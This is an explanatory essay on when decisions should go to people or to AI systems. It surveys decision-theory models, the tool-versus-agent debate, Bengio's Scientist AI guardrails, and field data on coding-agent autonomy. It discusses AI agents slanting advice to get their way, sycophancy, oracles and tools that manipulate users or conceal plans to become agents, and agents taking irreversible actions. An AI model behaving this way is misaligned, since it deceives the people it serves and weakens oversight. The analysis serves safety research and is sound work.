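Delay and attention are only part of the cost, since people and machines also make different mistakes. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to compare them. Someone or something has to detect a failure and respond. It can miss a real failure, or it can respond to a failure that isn't there, which is a false alarm. Leaving out the benefits of correct responses, which their method also counts, the expected cost of each candidate is:

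expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the probability that a failure is present, estimated before anyone looks at the evidence. The job goes to the person or the machine, whichever has the lower calculated cost.

At a hypothetical chemical plant, missing a pump failure costs $1 million and shutting the pump down needlessly costs $10,000. The software is quick to flag trouble that the operator is slow to suspect.

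| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost per check if 1 check in 100 finds a real failure | Expected cost per check if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 20% | 1% | $2,099 | $300 |
| Software | 2% | 5% | $695 | $520 |

When failures are fairly common, the software is much better because it misses so few. The operator is better when failures are ten times rarer, because almost every check is then on a healthy pump, where the only possible mistake is a false alarm, and the software raises more of those. The two cost the same when about one check in 450 involves a real failure.

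The same arithmetic helps explain why Auto GCAS waits so long to act. Pilots very rarely fail to pull out of a dive, so even a small rate of false alarms would have produced many more needless recoveries than rescues.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Engineers can't measure a miss rate well if failures hardly ever happen, and they can badly misjudge how much harm a mistake will do, as Boeing did with MCAS. A good average can also include a risk that nobody should accept, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria besides expected value.

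The consequences of a mistake may even change from one second to the next. Inagaki applied the same kind of reasoning to an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed, called V1, the crew should abandon the take-off. Above it, they should continue, climb and return to land, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and start braking if necessary. The sensor may be wrong, and other events, such as a burst tyre, can feel like an engine failure.

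He calculated the expected loss after an alert sounds, allowing for the chance that the pilot hesitates. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might be unable to tell whether the alert is genuine. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances. So it would be a mistake to give this decision permanently to either the pilot or the computer.

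The analysis also showed that leaving the decision to the pilot throughout was justified only if the display changed. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, and pilots can make mistakes working out which applies. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. When Inagaki and two colleagues tested this in an experiment, the new display improved decisions, but they were still less accurate than when people and computers passed authority between them.

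### When the better-informed party wants something different

In the cases so far, the person and the machine have wanted the same result. Economists have studied what happens when the party with better information wants something slightly different. Their examples are usually companies, but the problem also applies to a misaligned AI agent, meaning one whose aims don't quite match its user's.

In a simple example, a head office has to set a branch's repair budget. The best figure could be anything from $0 to $1 million, with every value equally likely, and only the branch manager knows it. Head office's loss is the square of its error in millions of dollars, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The manager always prefers a budget that exceeds the best figure by an amount b, called the bias. Both sides know b, which here is 0.1, or $100,000.

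If head office decides without asking, it should choose $500,000, the middle of the range. Its average loss is then 1/12, or 0.083. If it lets the branch manager decide, the budget is always $100,000 too high, and the loss is b², or 0.010.

Head office could also ask the manager for advice but make the decision itself. Suppose the best figure is $400,000, so the manager wants $500,000. If head office paid whatever figure it heard, the manager would report $500,000. If head office foresaw this and subtracted $100,000, the manager would report $600,000, and head office would have to subtract more. Head office therefore can't trust any exact figure the manager reports.

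Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what can survive of the advice. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, and found that the informed party reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right and they supplied a correct proof.)

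With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two ranges. The manager reports "low" if the best figure is below $300,000 and "high" if it is above. Head office then sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, either $150,000 or $650,000. A manager whose best figure is exactly $300,000 would like $400,000, which is equally far from both budgets. With a lower best figure the manager prefers $150,000, and with a higher one $650,000, so there is nothing to gain from misreporting. The advice is therefore truthful but very vague. The average loss is 0.031, which is lower than with guessing but about three times the loss from letting the manager decide.

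The same arithmetic for other biases gives the following losses.

| Bias b | Letting the manager decide | Taking advice | Deciding uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.27, the advice is worthless because the manager would report "high" whatever the truth was, but delegating is still better than guessing. Head office should keep the decision only when the bias is above about 0.29, for example at 0.35, because b² then exceeds 1/12.

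Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached this conclusion for a wider class of cases. A principal (the party who starts with the right to decide) does better to delegate than to take advice, as long as the conflict of interest with the agent is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because an agent who fears a veto proposes whatever will pass, so the proposal reveals less about what is best.

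Advice does badly in the model because the adviser slants it to get its way, so the result is not a general argument against approval points. A thermostat or a route planner doesn't slant its advice. If a machine reported the best figure honestly, head office could follow its advice and lose nothing, while delegating would still lose b². The case for delegating to honest machines therefore has to rest on saving time and attention, and it fails where asking takes little of either. Developers would have to test whether a particular AI agent slants its advice.

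### A small chance of a large bias

The model also assumes that head office knows the bias, so that it knows the most it can lose by delegating. Suppose instead that 999 branch managers in 1,000 have a bias of 0.1, and one has a bias of 10. That manager would spend $10 million more than is best on a branch that never needs more than $1 million, and nobody can pick this person out in advance. The expected loss from delegating is now:

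0.999 × 0.1² + 0.001 × 10² = 0.010 + 0.100 = 0.110

This is worse than guessing, which has a loss of 0.083. Delegation was the best choice by a wide margin before, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has made it the worst, even though head office would be happy with 999 out of 1,000 managers. This is largely because squaring the errors makes an error of 10 count ten thousand times as much as an error of 0.1. If the loss rose in proportion to the error, delegating would still be the best choice. Whether a disaster is worse than many small errors that add up to the same size is a judgement about the situation, but a steeply rising loss seems reasonable for deaths or irreversible damage.

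Advice limits the damage in this example because head office still decides the amount. The worst the rogue manager can do is say "high" and get $650,000, so the loss from taking advice is still about 0.031. The case for a veto is also stronger here, since a bias of 10 is extreme. A machine that was unsure what people wanted might ask them, but the model leaves this out because its informed party always knows the best figure.

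Head office can also let the manager decide up to a ceiling. With a limit of $900,000, the expected loss from an ordinary manager falls slightly, because the ceiling prevents some of the overspending. The rogue can now waste less than $1 million, and the expected loss across all managers drops to about 0.009. A ceiling can make delegation better than guessing even when every manager has a large bias. At a bias of 0.35, the expected loss is 0.123 with full delegation, 0.083 with guessing, and 0.065 with delegation up to $650,000. Operating limits on a machine work the same way, provided that the machine can't get round them.

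*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment on how people handle such limits when they don't know whether interests conflict. Participants played managers and workers choosing among three projects, A, B and C. Only the worker knew which of four situations applied. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, A was best for the manager and C for the worker, with B as a compromise. The manager could take the worker's advice, let the worker choose freely, or let the worker choose from a shorter list.

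Suppose the fourth situation has a 40% chance of occurring. Under the experiment's payoffs, a manager can expect 60 points from letting the worker choose freely, 64 from allowing only A, and 70 from removing only C. Without C, a worker whose interests conflict with the manager's settles for the compromise, and the worker keeps enough freedom to be useful in most other situations. However, both do badly whenever C was the best project.

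The participants imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But many managers kept the decision and relied on advice, and their choice between advice and delegation did not vary consistently with the likelihood of conflict. Advice was also more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted it mainly when those interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may be enough to make honesty worthwhile for workers whenever manager and worker want the same thing. The workers were people, some of whom may dislike lying, so the result is weak evidence about how an AI agent would advise.

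## Would a machine that only gives advice be enough?

An obvious way to avoid the dangers of autonomous AI is to build very capable systems that only give information or advice and leave every action to a person. Researchers call such a system a tool AI. Its advice could still be wrong, but someone would have a chance to notice the mistake before it did any harm. How much this protects people depends on whether they can judge the advice, and whether they would accept a tool AI when they could have a system that acts on its own.

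### A route planner for everything

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, for neglecting the idea. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of a passage from his critique, divides a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. It then either displays that action or carries it out. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a programmer who has written it can choose which second step to add.

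Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver is free to ignore. The program isn't rewarded if the driver accepts, so it has no incentive to mislead anyone. He thought that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, could work the same way. It might even help people work out how to build safe agents.

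*Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but a person reading the two plans would reject it.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that good advice may need fresh data, and that collecting data is itself an action. His tool would work with the data it had and report what else would be useful. People could let it gather more by itself once they had seen that this was safe. Others objected that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that this called for security measures, since people reckless enough to do it would probably ignore any theory of how to make agents safe.

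### Choosing what to tell the user

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year that displaying the best plan is harder than it sounds. A route planner can draw a line on a map, but a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps. The program therefore has to choose what to tell the user, and its designers have to specify what makes one explanation better than another.

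Suppose the designers score the program's explanations by how accurately the user can then predict what will happen. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that there is no way and that the patient will certainly die soon. In despair, the patient commits suicide. The explanation scores well because the patient correctly expected to die soon, and the death also meets the request by getting rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers score the final outcome instead, the highest-scoring explanation may be a false one that gets the user to do the right thing. If they score the user's happiness, it may be one that persuades the user to take drugs.

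A contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* objected that the program in the disease example is still built like an agent. A tool would use one process to find the answer and another to present it, so no part of it would choose the wording for its effect on the patient.

This is true of a route planner, but much less so of a language model. After the initial training on text, companies reward these models for answers that human raters prefer. The model produces an answer's content and wording in the same process, and the training has shaped both by their effect on readers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that such rewards push models towards answers that influence people instead of simply informing them. They cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear,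 as an example of misalignment that already exists. A chatbot that can only talk is therefore not quite the tool Karnofsky described.

Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the best choice, but thought that designing a safe one would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. He also disputed the idea that software normally gives advice. Computers move data around their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without waiting for a person's approval. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts were worried, but had changed his mind.

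### Advice that nobody can check

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a similar idea, the oracle, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle is an AI that people confine to answering questions. Karnofsky thought oracles were usually imagined as still having goals, whereas his tool would have none.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, summarises Bostrom's analysis. People can easily check some of an oracle's answers. For example, finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes about two dozen trial divisions by hand, but confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. An oracle that only answered questions of this kind would be fairly safe and very useful to mathematicians.

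The answers to most important questions are harder to check. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, scientists can't confirm this by reading the sequence, but they can test the protein in a laboratory and then in patients, as they do with drugs that human chemists propose. This takes years, but nobody has to trust the oracle. A government that asks an oracle how to respond to a military threat can't test the advice before acting on it.

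People could check a random sample of the answers, but this would give only limited protection. Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are harmful, and experts can check only 500. The sample has about a 60% chance of including none of the harmful answers. The experts may also fail to recognize a harmful answer that they do check. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, whom Branwen cites, pointed out that the summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that matters most to people.

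An oracle that pursues a goal could cause trouble through its answers alone. If its goal is to be right as often as possible, it could steer people towards asking easy questions, or towards changes that make the world easier to predict. Even a route planner with no goals changes the traffic it predicts, because thousands of drivers follow its advice and fill the quiet street it recommended.

### Why people would still choose agents

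Branwen argues that tool AI would not last even if it worked, because agents would be both more profitable and more capable.

The economic argument is that people want results, and advice is only a way to get them. A driver who asks for directions would usually prefer to arrive without driving. As software gets faster, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law), so a trading firm that keeps a human overseer will fall behind rivals that remove theirs.

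Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As programs improved, people mostly chose from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong part of the screen. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

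Chess suits this argument unusually well because the rules are fixed, the result is clear within hours, and a lost game harms nobody. In medicine or banking, one terrible mistake may outweigh the gains from years of faster work. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure towards them to continue. Companies now sell agents for many kinds of work, which fits his prediction. But he is predicting what people will build under competition, and they may build agents even if everyone would be safer with tools.

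### Acting in order to learn

Branwen's other argument does not depend on competition. He thinks agents will give better answers than tools, because choosing what to look up, what to test and how long to calculate is a kind of action.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a compound breaks down, and can run only ten tests. If a program has to choose all ten temperatures in advance, its best option is to space them evenly, which narrows the answer to a range of about 91 degrees. If it can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range with each test, which narrows the answer to a range of about one degree after ten tests.

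Similar choices occur throughout modern AI. Many neural networks learn which parts of an input to focus most of their computation on. Other programs choose which examples a network should train on next, or adjust the network's design. Branwen concludes that people who want the most intelligent system possible will eventually let it make more and more of these choices.

The chemistry example shows why this case for autonomy is weaker than it first appears. The program needs to choose the temperatures, but a technician can still run the tests, or the program can control one oven that cannot exceed a safe heat. The program doesn't need permission to spend money or send messages. Language models also learn much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any actions in the world. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone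 Dies*, makes the more worrying claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend. If so, limiting a system's permissions would not stop it from becoming more like an agent internally.

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, and it can also act. Where action doesn't help, it can decline to act and give the tool's answer. Where action does help, it can do better. In symbols, if T is the set of things a tool can do and A the larger set of things an agent can do, then

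best result in A ≥ best result in T

He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when it should stop acting. With that condition the proof is sound, but it is about performance and not about safety. The same reasoning also gives

worst result in A ≤ worst result in T

An agent that can delete a company's records might do so, even though it could leave them alone. When a decision-maker's aims may differ from those of the people it serves, removing options can improve the expected result, as the ceiling on the branch manager's budget did.

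### When the best plan is to build an agent

A tool might also recommend that it be given control. Suppose a company asks a planning tool how to cut its heating bill by 20%, using only resources the company already has, which include the tool itself. If managers adjust the heating every morning, they might save 10%. If they connect the tool to the boilers and let it make adjustments every minute, they might save 25%. The second plan scores higher, so the tool recommends it. If the company accepts, it has turned the tool into an agent.

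Armstrong makes this argument in *Tools want to become agents*. He thinks it applies to almost any goal, and more strongly as the tool becomes more capable. The plan could also be a complicated scheme that creates an agent as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so closely, that the tool in effect makes the decisions.

One reader objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be one. This is wrong if an agent is a system that uses other software to act on the world, because a planner can describe an action without taking it. But the objection raises a fair doubt about the word "want", since a program can rank plans without preferring that anyone adopt them. Armstrong suggests that a tool might even hide this part of its plan, though he says this would depend on how people had programmed it. To hide it, the tool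 would need preferences about what people do with its advice.

Another reader suggested that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop would be safe. Armstrong answered that even if the tool suggests one plan and then stops, that plan could be to build an agent.

His argument requires a tool that can treat itself as an available resource. A program that searches only road routes cannot propose converting itself. Armstrong agreed that it was unclear how far his simple case would apply to real systems. The heating example suggests that the advice would often be good, which is probably the main reason people would take it.

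### Many limited services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed something between a tool and a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many separate services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Together the services could do whatever a general AI could, including developing new services. No single system would need to pursue long-term goals of its own.

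To design a railway bridge, for example, engineers could have one service propose designs, another calculate the loads, and a third look for faults in the work of the other two. The engineers would then choose among the designs that passed this check. A service may also act, as when it runs software to test it. A service is safer than a general agent because its task is narrow and has an end.

But people can combine services that are not agents into an agent. A company could, for example, connect a planning service to others that buy goods and send messages, and feed the results back to the planner. Drexler does not deny that people will build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

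### Predicting without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its range of possible actions, and how far it pursues goals. Karnofsky's tool would be safer mainly because it could not act, whereas Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but pursue no goals, even hidden ones. Bengio and his colleagues want to use it to help scientists, block dangerous actions by AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

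The system would have one part that proposes theories to explain its data, and another that uses the theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities, which it would combine as follows:

probability of an answer = sum, over all theories, of (probability of the theory given the data × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose an engineer asks whether a vibrating pump will fail within a month. One theory is that a bearing is worn, and the other is that the pump is sound but loosely mounted. Both seem equally likely at first. The vibration has an unusual pattern, which would appear 70% of the time with a worn bearing and 30% of the time with a loose mounting. By Bayes' rule, the theories now have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the pump would fail within a month in 90% of cases with a worn bearing and in 10% with a loose mounting, the answer is

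0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

A real system would have far too many theories to add up, so a neural network would estimate the result. In the 2026 version of the design, it could either give a quick estimate directly or average over a small sample of possible explanations that another component proposes. It could also show the engineer those explanations.

An agent that wanted to deceive people could do the same calculation, so safety has to come from how developers train the system. They would first label its data so that "someone claimed X" remains distinct from "X is true". If a manufacturer advertises that its pumps never fail, the system would record this as the manufacturer's claim and separately estimate whether it is true. If a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, the system would treat the plea as a fact about the character that needs explaining. An ordinary language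 model learns to continue such text, and Bengio and his colleagues think it may pick up human drives from this.

They also require that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Suppose a bank would survive unless a forecast of its failure frightened customers into withdrawing their money. A forecast of failure and a forecast of survival would each come true if issued, so a system rewarded for success could learn to issue whichever one made its later work easier. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data and would earn no reward for anything that happened after it gave an answer. As a further precaution, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen in a world where the system did not exist or had no influence.

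Separate software would carry out actions such as searches, and the predictor would check each one for danger first. It would also check each answer before release. In the 2026 design, the check compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, with and without the action. If an action raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 blocks it. A rise from 1% to 1.1% adds only 0.10, so the guardrail allows it. Because the measure is relative, a rise from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 and is also blocked. Developers would have to decide whether to be that strict about very small risks.

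### How far the Scientist AI project has got

The 2025 paper was a proposal without equations. Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the system. The Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for the work in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026 the team published a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would lead it to do so.

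A simplified example shows why coordination matters. Suppose that hiding a dangerous plan takes false answers to 20 questions, and that each false answer has a 1% chance of happening by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10^40. But errors often share a cause, and one missing fact about a chemical could make all 20 answers wrong. The actual proof relies on different assumptions, chiefly that dangerous predictors are rare among those training could produce and that training does not favour them.

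Bengio and colleagues say that their argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not errors caused by missing data or too little computing power. It measures danger by what one could reasonably infer from the data, so the guardrail may let through a hazard that the data do not reveal. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse. The 2025 paper explains how somebody could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, doing it and reporting the result.

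The project also has a lot left to build. The 2026 paper lists what data labelling must achieve but gives no finished method for it, and this looks hard because people seldom mark which of their statements are facts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case resting on assumptions that the team proposes to test with experiments. The announcement also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That would be remarkable, but the team still has to show it with a working system that can compete with ordinary language models. LawZero is now researching how to extend the design to agents, which suggests that even its developers do not expect prediction alone to meet the demand.

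### What a tool-only economy might cost

If agents really are more productive, a society that did without them would be poorer. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates by how much. He compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them completely, both in ordinary work and in research. His equations for output are, in simplified notation:

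Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (L + w × N))^0.65

K is the stock of buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of w people, where w is between 1 and 10. If there were as many agents as workers and w were 1, output would immediately rise by 57%. If w were 10, output would rise to almost five times its original level.

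The number of agents depends on how much the economy invests in computers and how many agents each computer can run. Agents also add to the number of researchers, so technology can improve faster. Since nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
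|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times that of Tool World, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise this average a great deal. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output would be only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grows faster because agents are scarce and not much better than people.

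The model's assumptions favor agents over tools. In the model, tools increase output only by making researchers more productive, so there is no gain when a nurse or an accountant works faster with an AI tool. This helps explain why 20 years of AI tools raise output by just 3% in the model. The model also assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace any worker, and that the change causes no unemployment or unrest. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if agents still needed people to work alongside them. He presents the two economies as extremes, not forecasts.

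He also calculates that the other benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025 to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, they would have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times that output. A catastrophe could cost far more. If one would cost 100 times a year's output, and agents raised its probability by 3 percentage points, the expected loss would be three years' output, slightly more than the highest estimate of what Tool World would give up by 2045.

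## Why are AI agents given freedom to act, and how much do they have?

Sytsma's two economies are imaginary, but companies already sell AI agents that act for their users. In 2026, the makers of two well-known coding agents gave those agents more freedom, mainly because people find agents useful and dislike approving every step. How much freedom an agent has in practice depends on what its developer permits, what its user switches on and what the underlying model can handle. These three limits can differ widely for the same agent.

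### Three reasons to expect planning agents

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) asks whether developers will have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan. He defines planning as using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective, and then carrying them out. He is most concerned with planners whose model is broad enough to predict what would happen if they had more computing power, or if people tried to switch them off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but models only the board.

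He expects such systems mainly because they would be useful. Launching a product or running a series of experiments involves many steps that depend on one another, often with little room for trial and error. The same is true of many political and military tasks. A system that couldn't plan could help with parts of this work, but a person would have to connect those parts.

The best reason for doubt is that people have often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. Carlsmith thinks they have a poor record when they claim that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with very little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

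A company could also get the benefits of planning by combining programs that don't plan, as with Drexler's services, but the combination would itself be an agent. In Carlsmith's example, one program predicts how a business plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, and a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical. People could do some of this work, such as the ethical check, but Carlsmith expects growing pressure to automate that too as people become the slowest part of the system.

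Carlsmith's next reason concerns training methods. Suppose a company wants to automate 1,000 office tasks but has only a few examples of each. The cheapest approach might be to train one general planner that learns quickly, then adapt it to each task. The company would end up with a planner even if most of the tasks didn't need one. Carlsmith compares this to a world where the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, so people buy flammable tables even though nobody wants them to burn.

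This reason depends on which methods are cheapest, so a better method could remove it. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt at one. Specialised systems may also be cheaper where the work hardly varies, as in many factories.

Carlsmith suggests that a system trained intensively to predict text could begin to make and carry out plans internally even if nobody asked it to, and that its developers might be unable to tell. This is the most speculative of his reasons. Behaviour that looks planned may have a simpler cause, as when a squirrel buries nuts for the winter by instinct. This reason is also linked to his first, because training is more likely to produce planning where planning helps with the task.

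Carlsmith gives usefulness the most weight and says he would be substantially reassured if planning systems had no special advantage. Since then, developers have built agents on purpose and found customers for them. The possibility that a system could develop planning by accident now matters mostly for systems that people believe are only tools.

### What organisations allow

Organisations that use agents tend to give them little freedom to act. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They analysed the survey answers about 86 systems that were in use or on trial.

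Of the practitioners who gave their reasons for using agents, 80% wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to save hours of human work. Only 12% wanted to reduce risk. Few needed instant answers, and 66% could wait minutes or longer. Interviewed teams said that even agents that took minutes were about ten times faster than people doing the same work.

About 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 fixed the order of the work in advance. One team's agent, for example, prepares doctors' requests for insurance approval. It looks up the patient's cover, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. Another agent investigates faults in live software but can only read data and write reports, so an engineer has to make any repair. Only one team let its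 agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect the real system.

Builders may choose such short runs because errors accumulate with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps correctly but only a 37% chance of completing 100. Real agents catch some of their errors, especially in programming, where tests reveal many of them. Most of the other work in the interviews had no such quick check. The insurance agent's developers, for instance, may learn of a mistake only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is delayed.

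Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the biggest difficulty in development and that teams deliberately gave up some capability for more control. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) tested leading models in realistic working environments and also concluded that they were not yet reliable enough for long periods of autonomous work.

The survey can't establish how common these limits are. Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. The survey also came before the changes developers made to coding agents in 2026.

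### What users switch on

The most detailed figures on everyday use come from Anthropic, a company that sells agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of the company's records. One covers whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. The researchers could examine these calls only one at a time, without seeing the longer task each belonged to. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

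A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The longest turns grew much longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

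Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

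This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether anyone was watching the remaining 91% of turns. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It is also uncertain whether experience itself makes people more trusting. The approval figures cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted agents to have more autonomy from the start.

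In 32% of interruptions, the user wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it. The study doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments.

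The tool calls from customers' agents looked fairly safe on average. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The figure probably also makes agents look safer than a count of separate jobs would, because each tool call counts equally. An agent that makes 500 reversible file edits counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single email to a customer. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

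The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. People seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Building a compiler takes so many steps that approving each one is impractical.

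Some of the riskiest activity may not have been real. The researchers believed many apparent thefts of data were security tests, and they couldn't tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades had gone through. A customer might also check an agent's work later in a way the records don't show.

### What the models could handle

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its main argument is that the longest turns got steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out. If better models were the only cause, each release should have produced a jump. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably contributed.

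The company also found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less didn't seem to prevent better results, but it may not have caused them, since the models and the product improved over the same period.

The research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code, on the same measure as before, lasted around 42 minutes. The gap between these figures doesn't measure the size of any overhang, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and the Claude Code figure is how long the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

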